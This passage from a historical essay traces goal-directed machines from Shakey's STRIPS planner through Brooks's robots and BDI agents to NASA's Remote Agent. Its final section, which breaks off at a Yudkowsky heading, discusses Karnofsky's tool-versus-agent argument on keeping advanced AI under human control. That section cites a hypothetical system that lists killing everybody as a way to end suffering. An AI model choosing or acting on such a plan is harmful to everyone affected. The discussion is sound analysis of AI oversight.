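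| Precondition | The robot is in *r*, and *d* connects *r* with *s* | The robot and *b* are both in *r*, and *d* connects *r* with *s* |
| Delete list | The robot's old location | The old locations of the robot and *b* |
| Add list | The robot is in *s* | The robot and *b* are in *s* |

STRIPS first tries to prove the goal formula from the initial model, M0. The proof fails because the only box is in R2. It would succeed if the model contained INROOM(BOX1,R1), so STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list can supply that statement. PUSHTHRU can, if the object is BOX1 and the room at the end of the push is R1.

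The precondition of the push now becomes a subgoal. The robot and BOX1 must be in the same room, and a door must connect that room with R1. STRIPS can prove only part of this from M0. BOX1 is in R2, and D1 connects R2 with R1, but the robot is not in R2. The missing statement is INROOM(ROBOT,R2), which GOTHRU can supply.

The next subgoal is the precondition of GOTHRU, that the robot is in a room with a door to R2. This is already true in M0, so STRIPS applies GOTHRU(D1,R1,R2) and produces the model M1. It then goes back to the precondition of the push, proves it from M1, applies PUSHTHRU(BOX1,D1,R2,R1) and produces M2. The goal formula follows from M2, so the plan is complete.

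| Statement about | M0, at the start | M1, after GOTHRU | M2, after PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's room | INROOM(ROBOT,R1) | INROOM(ROBOT,R2) | INROOM(ROBOT,R1) |
| The box's room | INROOM(BOX1,R2) | INROOM(BOX1,R2) | INROOM(BOX1,R1) |
| What BOX1 is | BOX(BOX1) | BOX(BOX1) | BOX(BOX1) |
| Door D1 | CONNECTS(D1,R1,R2) | CONNECTS(D1,R1,R2) | CONNECTS(D1,R1,R2) |
| Door D2 | CONNECTS(D2,R2,R3) | CONNECTS(D2,R2,R3) | CONNECTS(D2,R2,R3) |
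| All doors | If a door leads from one room to another, it also leads back | The same | The same |

STRIPS finds the steps in the reverse of the order in which the robot performs them. It selects the push first, and adds the trip through the door only because the push requires it. The person who typed the goal did not ask for the robot to be in R2. Being in R2 is an example of what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, and of a simple instrumental goal, which a machine seeks only because it helps to reach another objective.

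### What an action leaves unchanged

Most of the statements in the table stay the same. To a person this is too obvious to mention, but a logical proof can use only what the statements imply. The fact that the robot has gone to R2 does not imply that the box is still where it was or that D2 still leads to R3. The frame problem is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

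Cordell Green, a colleague at SRI, had built a planner that treated planning as one long proof. For each action, it needed a separate statement for every kind of fact the action did not affect, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. With 12 actions and 20 kinds of fact, the programmers might have to write more than 200 statements. The planner would also have to reuse them after every step to prove that each object it needed was still in its place.

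Nilsson and Fikes instead adopted the convention that an operator lists only what changes, and STRIPS treats everything else as unchanged. This saves a lot of work, but some facts depend on others. When the robot pushes one of two adjacent boxes away, for example, any statement that they are next to each other must also be removed from the model. The programmers therefore stored with each such statement a list of the basic facts it depended on, and the software deleted the statement if any of those facts had been removed.

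The convention still leaves gaps. Suppose a toolbox is standing on BOX1 when the robot pushes BOX1 into R1. The lists for PUSHTHRU include only the robot and the object it pushes, so in the new model the toolbox is still in R2. The warehouse robot from earlier could shove crate 4 against the fire door for the same reason. If its operators leave out what happens to obstacles, the planner can't distinguish a plan that blocks the fire door from one that doesn't. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and added that many years passed before Vladimir Lifschitz and others made the idea precise.

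### PLANEX and the triangle table

The finished plan is a list of two actions, and the list itself is no more flexible than the slots on Devol's magnetic drum. If the box slipped off the push bar and the robot went on to the next action, it would fail just as the taught arm failed with the displaced crate. Fikes and Nilsson point out that most earlier work on problem solving had dealt with chess, puzzles and theorems, where an action always has the result given in its description. With a real robot, the state after an action often differed from the planned one.

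Fikes and colleagues ruled out making a new plan after every step because a single plan took minutes to compute. They wanted PLANEX to skip steps that had become unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, and call STRIPS again only when neither would help. To do this, PLANEX needed a record of what each step was for.

STRIPS records this information in a triangle table. Each row lists the facts that one step of the plan needs, and the last row lists those that the goal needs. The columns show whether each fact comes from the initial model or an earlier step. Before storing the table, the software replaces names such as R2 with variables wherever the plan would work as well with another room. The table for fetching the box is as follows, with *p* and *q* standing for any two rooms.

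| | From the initial model | Added by GOTHRU | Added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: needed for GOTHRU | The robot is in *p*; a door connects *p* with *q* | | |
| Row 2: needed for PUSHTHRU | BOX1 is in *q*; a door connects *q* with R1 | The robot is in *q* | |
| Row 3: needed for the goal | BOX1 is a box | | BOX1 is in R1 |

Before each action, PLANEX checks whether the rest of the plan can still succeed from the present state. The SRI team called the facts that must hold for this a kernel. The kernel for a row contains the facts in that row and every row below it, except those in columns that belong to actions not yet performed. The kernel for row 2, for example, requires that BOX1 is a box, that the robot and BOX1 are in the same room, and that a door connects this room with R1. If all of this is true, the push can go ahead, whatever happened before.

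PLANEX checks the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal.

| Order of checking | What must be true | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | BOX1 is in R1 | The robot stops |
| Row 2 | The robot and BOX1 are in the same room, which has a door to R1 | The robot pushes BOX1 into R1 |
| Row 1 | The robot is in a room next to the one that contains BOX1, and that room has a door to R1 | The robot goes to the room that contains BOX1 |
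| None of these | | STRIPS makes a new plan |

If everything goes well, PLANEX finds row 1 true, then row 2, then row 3, and the robot performs the two actions in order. If the box slips off the push bar before it reaches the door, the robot and the box are both still in R2, so row 3 is false, row 2 is true and the robot pushes again. If somebody carries BOX1 into R1 while the robot is on its way to R2, row 3 becomes true as soon as the new location enters the model, and the robot stops without pushing anything.

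Suppose somebody has moved the box to R3. No door leads from R3 to R1, so none of the rows succeeds and STRIPS has to plan again from the new state. The new plan has three steps: go through D2 to R3, push the box into R2, and then push it into R1.

PLANEX checks only the facts that the rest of the plan needs. The push also brings the robot into R1, but the goal does not require this, so the final check does not include the robot's location. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that plans to push a certain box under a window and climb on it to close the window. If another box is already there, PLANEX can use that one instead. They note that Shakey could not close windows.

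The goal formula and this checking separate Shakey from a machine that replays a tape. Devol's arm also uses feedback, but it compares the position of its head with a recorded number, while PLANEX compares the state of the rooms with what the objective still requires. Shakey's behaviour is goal-directed by the test of the previous section, because when an experimenter moves the box, the robot's actions change in ways that still bring it to R1.

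PLANEX responds the same way whether the box moved by accident or because a person decided to move it. If someone changes their mind about the box and carries it back to R2 just before the last check, row 1 is then true, so the robot will go through the door and fetch the box again. To prevent this, the person has to cancel the goal or stop the program.

The checking is also only as reliable as the world model. Fikes and Nilsson note that PLANEX assumes the information from the sensors is correct. It does not look for more evidence when a fact is uncertain.

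### Seven rooms and some painted boxes

Nilsson reprints the plan for an experiment that the team later carried out and filmed. Shakey starts in the Unimate room, which shares its name with the factory arm. A person types an order to use BOX2 to block a door of the room that has a clock on its wall. A program called ENGROB translates the English into a goal formula, and STRIPS plans a route through the "mystery room", whose contents are missing from Shakey's model. The experimenters then put a box in front of the door Shakey is about to use.

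The camera detects that the way is blocked. A vision program measures the new box, names it BOX3 and adds it to the model, with the optimistic assumption that the robot can push it. PLANEX finds that the same plan works with a fourth room in the middle, and sends the robot that way. Fikes and colleagues report that this detour succeeded. The next task is to clear the door that BOX3 blocks, and STRIPS can reuse four steps of the first plan to get there.

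An earlier version of the robot solved a similar problem in October 1969. According to a photo caption on the page *1967* of the robot history site Cyberneticzoo, Shakey was told to push a box off a platform that it could not reach from the floor. The robot pushed a ramp against the platform, rolled up the ramp and pushed the box off.

Planning took a long time. Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS five tasks of increasing difficulty, first without and then with the plans it had stored from earlier tasks. The times include generalising each new plan for later use.

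| Task | Time without stored plans | Time with stored plans | Steps, with stored plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push two boxes together and go to the next room | 3 min 5 s | 3 min 5 s | 4 |
| The same, starting in a different room | 9 min 42 s | 3 min 54 s | 6 |
| Go through two doors, the second of them closed | 7 min 3 s | 6 min 34 s | 5 |
| Enter a room and push three boxes together | 14 min 9 s | 4 min 37 s | 6 |
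| Go through three doors, one of them closed, and push four boxes into two pairs | No plan found | 9 min 13 s | 11 |

The STRIPS search followed fairly few dead ends. For the three-box task, without stored plans, it produced 51 states and subgoals, 15 of which led to the solution. Much of the time probably went into proofs, because STRIPS had to call a theorem prover whenever it checked a goal or precondition against a model of about 160 statements. The computer's main memory held less than one megabyte. These tasks tested planning, and the robot could not have carried out the ones with closed doors because it had no way of opening a door.

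Generalising a plan could also introduce mistakes. A plan to push one box to one place and a second box to another place has a variable for each box. If STRIPS later assigned the same box to both variables, it appeared to have a plan for putting one box in two places at once. The programmers fixed this by making the software record that the result holds only if the boxes are different.

The robot moved "very slowly", according to the reports, though Nilsson gives no speed. Its camera needed about ten seconds to warm up before each picture. Its surroundings, "real, but contrived" in the words of one report, consisted of seven rooms and eight doors, with a few boxes and wedges that the engineers had painted in plain colours. They replaced black with red because black paint reflected too little light to the range-finder. Evenly spaced ceiling lights removed most shadows. Even so, the program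 that looked for obstacles sometimes mistook the texture of the floor tiles for an obstacle.

The team called its first step towards a general ability to see "very small indeed", which agrees with Samuel's later explanation of why automatic factories were so slow to arrive. Shakey could choose its own means in 1971, but only in rooms that people had simplified until a short list of statements described nearly everything that mattered. SRI removed uncertainty from these rooms so that the robot could work with very poor sensing, much as factories removed it so that a taught arm could work with none.

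### What STRIPS left out, and what planners kept

The builders knew the main restrictions early on. In 1972, the year of the planning tests, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson predicted in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* that people would one day call such plans "simple". Each plan was a single sequence of actions for one robot with one goal, in surroundings that did not otherwise change. Fikes and Nilsson later added that STRIPS treated every action as if it took no time. Such a planner cannot arrange for two things to happen at once or for a job to be finished by noon. It also cannot allow for a forklift that will cross the aisle in ten seconds, although PLANEX can recover after the forklift has moved a crate.

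They also suspected that any early progress had required these severe simplifications. For many years, most research on automatic planning, including some work on changing surroundings, used the STRIPS framework. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the whole approach from 1986 onwards. In 1999, a planner that controlled a NASA spacecraft could schedule activities that overlapped in time.

Planning researchers still describe actions in much the same way. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), introduced in 1998, gives each action parameters, a precondition and effects. Effects that make statements false replace the delete list. The simplest version of PDDL is still called STRIPS, and extensions add durations and quantities such as fuel.

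The search methods have changed more. Many modern planners work forwards from the initial state, which Nilsson and Fikes thought impractical, but they try the most promising states first. To judge how promising a state is, they often solve an easier problem in which actions add facts but never delete them. In the box example, the robot would then count as being in both R1 and R2 after going through the door. That is impossible, but solving the easier problem still gives a useful estimate, that the goal is two actions away. Some recent robots use a language model to translate a person's request into a PDDL goal, the job ENGROB did for Shakey.

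## 1986–1999: the case against stored goals, and the layered designs that answered it

Shakey kept a statement of its goal and a model of its rooms in one computer, and every plan depended on both. From 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT argued that this design was a mistake and that a capable robot needs neither a central world model nor a stored goal. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) held that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out. A robot that senses the right things often enough does not have to keep a description of the room and correct it after every move, which was the task that gave Shakey's builders the frame problem.

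Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, life took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, while people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. He concluded that moving and sensing the surroundings is the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do both. He acknowledged that the same dates could also mean that progress sped up once animals had symbols, so engineers should begin with symbols. He answered that the mobile robots built on symbols had performed worse than his.

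The robots Brooks described in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) had parallel "activity producers", each with its own connection to the sensors and motors, instead of separate modules for perception, planning and movement that pass descriptions to one another. Brooks rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine" but not, as some critics thought, every internal description of the world. A later historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that a robot may contain partial models of its surroundings.

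### Allen's three layers

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture, and the first robot to use it was Allen. Allen had sonar to measure the distance to nearby objects and odometry, which uses the turning of a robot's wheels to estimate how far it has travelled. A separate computer ran its control program, which had three layers.

The first layer keeps the robot from hitting things. It treats every sonar echo as a push away from the object, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. If the sum of the pushes is large enough, the robot moves in the direction of that sum. A separate reflex halts the robot if something is right in front of it as it moves forward. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away.

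The second layer makes the robot wander by choosing a random heading every ten seconds or so. The third uses the sonar to look for distant places and tries to steer the robot towards them.

Suppose a chair stands 1 metre to Allen's left and a wall 2 metres ahead. Write each push as a pair of numbers, the first for forward and the second for right. The chair pushes with strength 1/1² = 1 to the right, and the wall with strength 1/2² = 0.25 backward. If the wandering layer now asks for a forward movement of strength 1, the sum is

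(0, 1) + (−0.25, 0) + (1, 0) = (0.75, 1),

so the robot moves off about 53 degrees to the right of straight ahead. No part of the program contains a plan for getting round the chair. The third layer handles such detours in the same way as a homing torpedo. It asks for a heading, finds from the odometry that the robot has gone somewhere else, and sends a correction.

Each layer is a network of finite state machines, small program units that switch between a few states when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Wires carry messages between the units, and a higher layer overrides a lower one by tapping into one of its wires. If the tap inhibits the wire, a message from above blocks the lower layer's messages. If the tap suppresses them, it also puts its own message in their place, which the receiving unit processes as if it came from the lower layer. On most of the robots the effect lasted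 two ticks of the clock, or 0.08 seconds, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages or the lower layer would regain control.

In Allen, the wandering layer suppresses the direction that the first layer has computed, but it includes the pushes from obstacles in its own sum. The halt reflex still works as before. An engineer can therefore test the first layer until it is reliable and then add the next without changing the first. The programs were also so small that Brooks's group fitted three layers for the toy cars Tom and Jerry onto a single chip with 256 logic gates.

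Müller (2007) notes in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* that Allen has no model of its world that it could use for planning or reasoning, though the states of its logic gates depend on its surroundings and could be said to represent them. The torpedo's rudder control also represents the ship in this weak sense.

### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its arm alone had 15 separate behaviours, and none of the robot's behaviours sent messages to any other. A program that recognised can-like shapes with a laser turned the robot until the arm was in front of a can. The arm's programs monitored the wheels and began the arm's search when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and once it had closed, the arm drew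 back. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the robot would take it as if it had found the can itself.

If somebody moves a can to the other side of the desk, Herbert can still end up holding it. Like the crate robot that follows a policy, Herbert is goal-directed, but it stores no description of a can in its gripper. Brooks wrote of "seemingly goal-directed behavior" that emerges from simpler behaviours with no goal. "Seemingly" fits what Herbert stores, but it is misleading about the robot's behaviour, because Herbert did remove cans from desks.

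Unusual cases show what such a robot responds to, as the noisemaker did with the torpedo. Herbert's hand would presumably close on a marker pen as readily as on a can. Another program from the laboratory seemed to pick out a moving object and pursue it, whether a rubbish bin on a string, a toy car or a pink plastic flamingo. Brooks reports that the program had no internal notion of an identifiable object.

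The difference also matters to the owner. Shakey's operators could type a new goal, but to make Herbert collect cups, its builders would have had to change its behaviours. An owner also couldn't cancel the objective for one particular can, because Herbert had no list to remove it from. The owner could switch the robot off or move the can.

Brooks's own laboratory soon built a robot, Toto, with something closer to a stored goal. Toto explored a building, assigned one unit of its network to each landmark, and linked the units for neighbouring places. When a person pressed a button to send it somewhere, activity spread along the links from the unit for that place and steered the robot there. No data structure listed the route, but the active unit seems to have served as a stored destination, since it stood for a place the robot had not yet reached and a person could choose a different place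 without rewiring anything.

### Kirsh and the things not in view

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) tried to establish where designs like Allen must fail. He understood Brooks to hold that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. In Kirsh's sense, a creature with the concept of a dog can recognise the same dog from different sides and on different days, apply what it knows about animals to dogs, and think about a dog that is not there.

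Kirsh agreed that perception can control more behaviour than most researchers supposed. In a jigsaw puzzle, whether a piece fits depends on the piece and the gap, and one correct placement never spoils another, so the player has to look carefully but needn't think ahead. Perception is enough for a task if the surroundings provide enough cues and an action that looks right now cannot prevent success later.

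Many ordinary tasks do not meet these conditions. Kirsh's examples include predicting other people, preparing for events that the senses cannot detect, following advice or a recipe, solving a problem before acting, and creating something new. Even making tea for guests requires some of this. Pouring and stirring may need only perception, but the number of cups depends on people in another room, and a good arrangement of the tray depends on what is still to go on it and on the path to the parlour. Someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will recognise him from far away because they expect a person on crutches, and that expectation comes from what they were told, not from anything in view.

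The warehouse raises the same difficulties. The policy "if the gripper is empty, drive towards crate 7" works while the camera can detect crate 7. If crate 7 is behind a stack, the robot has to remember where it was, or search without repeatedly covering the same aisle. If dock B is full, the robot has to make room, and a crate put in the wrong place may block the door it needs next. A designer could add a behaviour for each of these cases, but would then be listing failures in advance, as the programmers of 1983 did.

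Brooks's strongest point was speed, because a robot that consults its memory before every movement will be too slow to avoid the chair. Kirsh answered that a speaker chooses among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds, so thinking with concepts can be fast. That is true of brains, but it was little help to an engineer in 1991. Kirsh also admitted that nobody could settle the matter without knowing how long a given creature takes to consult its memory. One of the unsolved problems Brooks listed was how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together. He called the two approaches "somewhat complementary" and left combining them to others.

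### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Engineers in Australia were among those who combined them. They started from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 argument that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and are not just a mixture of beliefs and desires. For example, a traveller who has decided to take the bus no longer compares it with the train and instead looks for the bus stop.

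Richard Taylor's 1950 account of purpose used only desire and belief, and so did the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent always picks the action with the best expected result. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that real agents need time to work out which action is best. The longer they deliberate, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions behind their choice. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) turned Bratman's theory into a formal logic of belief, desire and intention (BDI), in which intention has the same standing as belief.

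*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives the three terms modest meanings in a working program. Beliefs are the program's information about its surroundings, which may be no more than a database or a variable. Desires are its objectives, which may conflict with one another. Intentions are the courses of action it has currently chosen. These definitions are compatible with Hans Jonas's view that machines lack needs, since a database can record an order for a crate without the crate mattering to anything.

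The program repeats a loop:

1. It reads a queue of recent events and generates options. If an order for crate 7 has arrived, the options may be to fetch the crate now or to finish the present delivery first.
2. It selects one or more options and adds them to its intentions.
3. If an intention calls for an action at this moment, it performs that single action.
4. It adds any new events from outside to the queue.
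5. It drops the desires and intentions that it has achieved.
6. It drops those that have become impossible.

Since the loop returns to the event queue after every action, the robot can react to a forklift while carrying out a plan. Rao and Georgeff warn that the loop in its pure form is not practical, because working out everything that follows from the agent's beliefs could take unlimited time. Their working systems store only simple facts about the present and choose from a library of human-written plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions under which it applies, and its actions or subgoals. Because such an agent mostly selects among existing plans, it can act sooner but has less freedom in its means than STRIPS, which could combine its operators in an order nobody had thought of.

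In this design, an intention is a commitment to a plan, and the designer must decide what ends that commitment. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of agent, which would differ in the warehouse as follows.

| Kind of agent | A lorry has taken crate 7 away | The manager cancels the order |
|---|---|---|
| Blindly committed: accepts no change that conflicts with its commitment | Keeps trying to deliver it | Delivers the crate anyway |
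| Single-minded: gives up if its beliefs change | Gives up | Delivers the crate anyway |
| Open-minded: gives up if its beliefs or its desires change | Gives up | Gives up |

The second column of results shows how much control a person keeps. A cancelled order changes what the robot is supposed to achieve, and only the open-minded agent acts on that change. Single-mindedness still has uses. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and others for shared jobs such as modelling the wind. The agent that set the landing order kept to it until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer arrive on time. It did not reconsider the order just because the wind changed, although decision theory would have required a new calculation.

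### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan, using simulated agents that scored points by reaching targets that appeared and vanished on a grid. A bold agent carried out each plan to the end before reconsidering, and a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when it changed fast.

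A small calculation for the warehouse shows why. Suppose crate 7 is 12 steps away, and taking a step, making a plan and checking a plan each take one unit of time. On some trips, a colleague removes the crate just after the robot's third step, and the robot discovers this only when it next checks its plan or finishes the 12 steps.

| When the robot plans | Time if the crate stays | Time until it finds that the crate has gone |
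|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 13 | 13 |
| Before every fourth step | 15 | 6 |
| Before every step | 24 | 7 |

If the crate disappears on a share *q* of the trips, the average time for the most cautious robot is

24(1 − *q*) + 7*q* = 24 − 17*q*.

This is less than 13 only if *q* is above 11/17, or about 65%. The robot that checks before every fourth step averages 15 − 9*q*, which beats the bold robot once *q* passes about 22%. In this example, it always beats the robot that checks before every step. Faster planning favours frequent checking. If planning takes a tenth of a unit, checking before every step beats the bold robot once the crate disappears on about 11% of trips.

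Rao and Georgeff concluded that an agent should store its chosen course of action and reconsider it at intervals or after important changes. Brooks's robots did not need to do this, because they kept no long plan that could go out of date.

By then, some engineers were describing robots in terms normally reserved for people. Oliver Selfridge and Judy Franklin claimed in 1990 that a useful robot must be a responsible agent and more than a programmed artifact. If "responsible" means that the machine can take on a job, keep at it through difficulties and drop it for good reasons, an open-minded agent partly meets this requirement. But it is still a programmed artifact, because people wrote its plans and the rule for dropping them, and nothing in its design makes it appropriate to blame the machine.

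### Deep Space 1: a timetable or a goal

The clearest contrast between commands and goals comes from Deep Space 1, a spacecraft NASA launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. One was Remote Agent, a program that received goals from the ground and worked out the commands on board. Spacecraft normally follow timed sequences of commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes how a large, skilled team on the ground prepares every step of these sequences and checks it against the operating rules.

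*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) illustrates a goal with an order to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and thrust 90% of the time. The times in the sequence below are invented for comparison.

| | Timed command sequence | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| What the ground sends | 09:00 put engine on standby; 09:10 turn to asteroid; 10:20 take pictures; 10:50 turn back; 12:00 start engine | Photograph these asteroids this week and thrust 90% of the time |
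| Who works out the steps | The team on the ground | The planner on board |
| If a turn takes too long | The camera still starts at 10:20 | The pictures wait for the turn, and later tasks move |
| If the camera fails | The spacecraft usually waits for the ground team to step in | The planner makes a new plan for whatever it can still achieve |

The goal leaves open how to schedule the pictures. Thrusting for 90% of a 168-hour week leaves 16.8 hours for everything else. Remote Agent's rules did not allow pictures while the engine was thrusting, and the engine could run only while the spacecraft pointed in a constant direction, so turns use up those hours too. Suppose each turn takes an hour and each set of pictures half an hour. Turning to one asteroid, photographing it and turning back then takes 2.5 hours, so six asteroids fit into the week. If the spacecraft photographs two asteroids before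 it turns back, each pair takes four hours and eight asteroids fit. A planner could find this pairing by searching, even though the order does not mention it.

The goals used in flight were to spend an hour a day finding the spacecraft's position and to thrust for at most 12 hours. The 90% order was only an illustration.

### Planner, executive and diagnosis

The planner, one of Remote Agent's three main parts, began with an incomplete plan that contained only the starting state and the goals, and added tasks until every rule was satisfied. Finding the spacecraft's position required pictures of asteroids with known paths, which the navigation software selected at the planner's request. The camera had to point at the asteroid, so the planner added a turn. An engine task required 2,416 watts, a constant direction, and a period on standby before and after. Unlike STRIPS, the planner gave each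 task a place in time and could let tasks overlap. A plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute, about as long as Shakey's worst cases or longer, but the spacecraft could usually wait.

The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands. Each of its goals was a state that had to hold for a period, such as a device being on between two times. If the executive found the device off during that period, it turned it back on, which is feedback in the 1943 sense. It could pursue several such goals at once and move tasks within permitted time ranges.

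The diagnosis program, Livingstone, worked out what state the hardware was in. It tracked each command, used a model of the spacecraft's components to predict the sensor readings, and compared the predictions with the actual readings. If they disagreed, it looked for the most likely combination of faults that would explain the actual readings. For example, the executive might order the camera on, after which the switch sensor reads "off" but the current to the camera is normal. A broken sensor would explain both readings, but a broken switch wouldn't explain the normal current. Once it had a diagnosis, Livingstone recommended the least drastic repair, which might be to repeat a command, reset a unit or use a spare.

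If the repair worked, the plan continued. If no repair was left to try, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan from the planner. Unlike Shakey's checking program, which treated sensor readings as correct, Livingstone could diagnose a faulty sensor.

People on the ground could choose how much control to give the spacecraft. They could send an ordinary sequence for the executive to run, send a plan made on Earth, or send goals and leave the planning to the spacecraft. A single command could disable Remote Agent, and the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could issue that command without waiting for the ground.

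### May 1999

Remote Agent took control shortly after 11 a.m. on Monday, 17 May. The engineers were soon alarmed because the planner was searching along a different path from the one it had followed in rehearsals, although conditions seemed the same. It still produced a correct plan. The engineers later found that the asteroid file on board differed from their copy, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

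The first simulated fault made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. Remote Agent could not repair it, so it made a new plan that left the camera on and allowed for the power the camera used. Nayak and colleagues report that the mission's managers did not want the camera switched off, because they were concerned about the effect on its temperature. The engineers therefore kept the simulated fault active for the whole run, controlling Remote Agent by giving it false information when they might have added a rule to its model.

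Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday it became clear that Remote Agent had not stopped the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The bug depended on tiny differences in timing. It had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), an announcement from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission.

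The stored goal allowed at most 12 hours of thrust, but the executive, which had to act on this limit, was stuck. The diagnosis program modelled only the spacecraft's hardware, so it could not diagnose a fault in the executive. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the engineers used the executive's low-level commands to gather information before they stopped the experiment. By late afternoon they had diagnosed the fault, using clues that, according to JPL's announcement, Remote Agent provided.

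They also wrote a correction, and designed and tested a new six-hour experiment overnight. The mission's managers accepted the experiment but declined to send the correction because it had not been tested enough. They judged that the bug was very unlikely to recur in six hours, so they flew the faulty software with goals that were a few days old.

The second run, on Friday, included three more simulated faults. Remote Agent restarted an electronics unit that had stopped responding, correctly traced a fault to a sensor instead of the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared stuck shut. A real fault also occurred when a message about the ion engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, which left the software with a wrong estimate of that state. The error did no harm this time. Bernard and colleagues write that they had known about this weakness and that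 repeating such messages regularly would have avoided the problem.

The two runs met all of the experiment's objectives. They show that a program given goals could control some of a spacecraft's systems for about 35 hours in total and handle faults, most of which the engineers had chosen. They are weaker evidence of how the program would have coped with unexpected events over a year.

### Testing a program that makes its own plans

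A team can inspect a timed sequence line by line before sending it, but the Remote Agent team had to test a program that might produce any of a huge number of sequences. During the two-day experiment, a fault might force the planner to start again at any of 172,800 seconds. The engineers identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. They found two new bugs and estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of the possible starting moments.

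Earlier tests had missed more serious problems. The tests were designed for turns of at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. One failure depended on a combination of three values (the engine's start-up time, the time to the next set of pictures and the length of a turn), but the automatic tests covered only pairs.

Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent was the same in kind as the fault protection spacecraft already had, since both act on the state of the machine without a direct order. They say its behaviour is predictable within an envelope. This seems a fair description of the control people had. They could not list every plan beforehand, but they wrote the rules each plan had to obey, limited the commands the program could issue, and kept a way to turn it off. The rules were hard to get right, though, and the engineers named unexpected interactions between parts of the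 model as one of their main difficulties.

### Goals on later missions

Later missions have more often given software control of particular choices than of a whole spacecraft. From 2003, NASA's satellite Earth Observing-1 used software to search its own images for events that scientists had chosen in advance, such as eruptions and floods. When the software found one, an onboard planner could change the satellite's schedule to take another look.

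The Mars rovers Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance have used software called AEGIS to pick rocks for closer study. Scientists describe the kind of rock they want, and the software finds one in the rover's pictures and aims an instrument at it, without waiting for people on Earth to see the pictures. Perseverance also has a planner that can reschedule the day's work on board, for instance when an activity ends early. People still choose the activities, and the planner chooses their timing within limits.

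In December 2025 Perseverance made two drives along routes that a generative AI model on Earth had proposed. The model used images taken from orbit to select a series of points for the rover to drive through, and engineers checked the routes before sending them. The model, rather than the rover, therefore chose much of the means. Perseverance received a list of points, which is closer to the old timed sequence than to the goals that Deep Space 1 received in 1999.

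## 2012–2026: whether advanced AI can be kept a tool

The AI model that proposed Perseverance's routes could only make suggestions, and engineers decided what to send to Mars. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought in 2012 that far more powerful systems should work the same way. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) reviewed a charity that was trying to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals compatible with human wishes. He objected that its staff seemed to assume such an AI would act by itself, when it could simply advise.

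### The same calculation with a different last step

Karnofsky distinguishes tool AI from agent AI by what each does with its answer. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. Tool AI then displays that action, with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas agent AI carries it out.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. Suppose Google Maps and a self-driving car both find that the drive home takes 18 minutes by the ring road, 21 through the town and 26 along the river. Google Maps lists the routes, and a driver who needs a pharmacy picks the town, whereas the car takes the ring road. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion thread about his article, one contributor contrasted the question "What's the quickest route to get to my house?" with the order "Take me to my house". The contributor added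 that replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan" throughout a program would turn a tool into an agent.

In the engineering sense, the route planner is more than a tool to the same degree as the car, because its software also finds the means. Karnofsky's claim was about control. With tool AI, a person sees the plan before anything happens. *Tools versus agents*, another response to his article, describes a hypothetical system that looks for ways to prevent human suffering and finds two, killing everybody and curing all diseases. A person who reads that list can reject the first option.

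Karnofsky also thought that such a program might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect it to mislead anyone. Neither the calculation nor the display is an instruction to bring something about, so he called it a category error to say that the program wants anything. He believed that programs were normally tools. Even Watson, the IBM system that had competed on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could list its best answers with a score for each and leave a person to give the response.

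Some critics had told Karnofsky that an advanced system must collect data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. He answered that the program can treat its present data as fixed and explain what else people should collect and why. Other critics expected people racing for power to build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply the charity's safety theories, and that the remedy was security to prevent them from launching such an agent.

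### Yudkowsky: the search and the explanation

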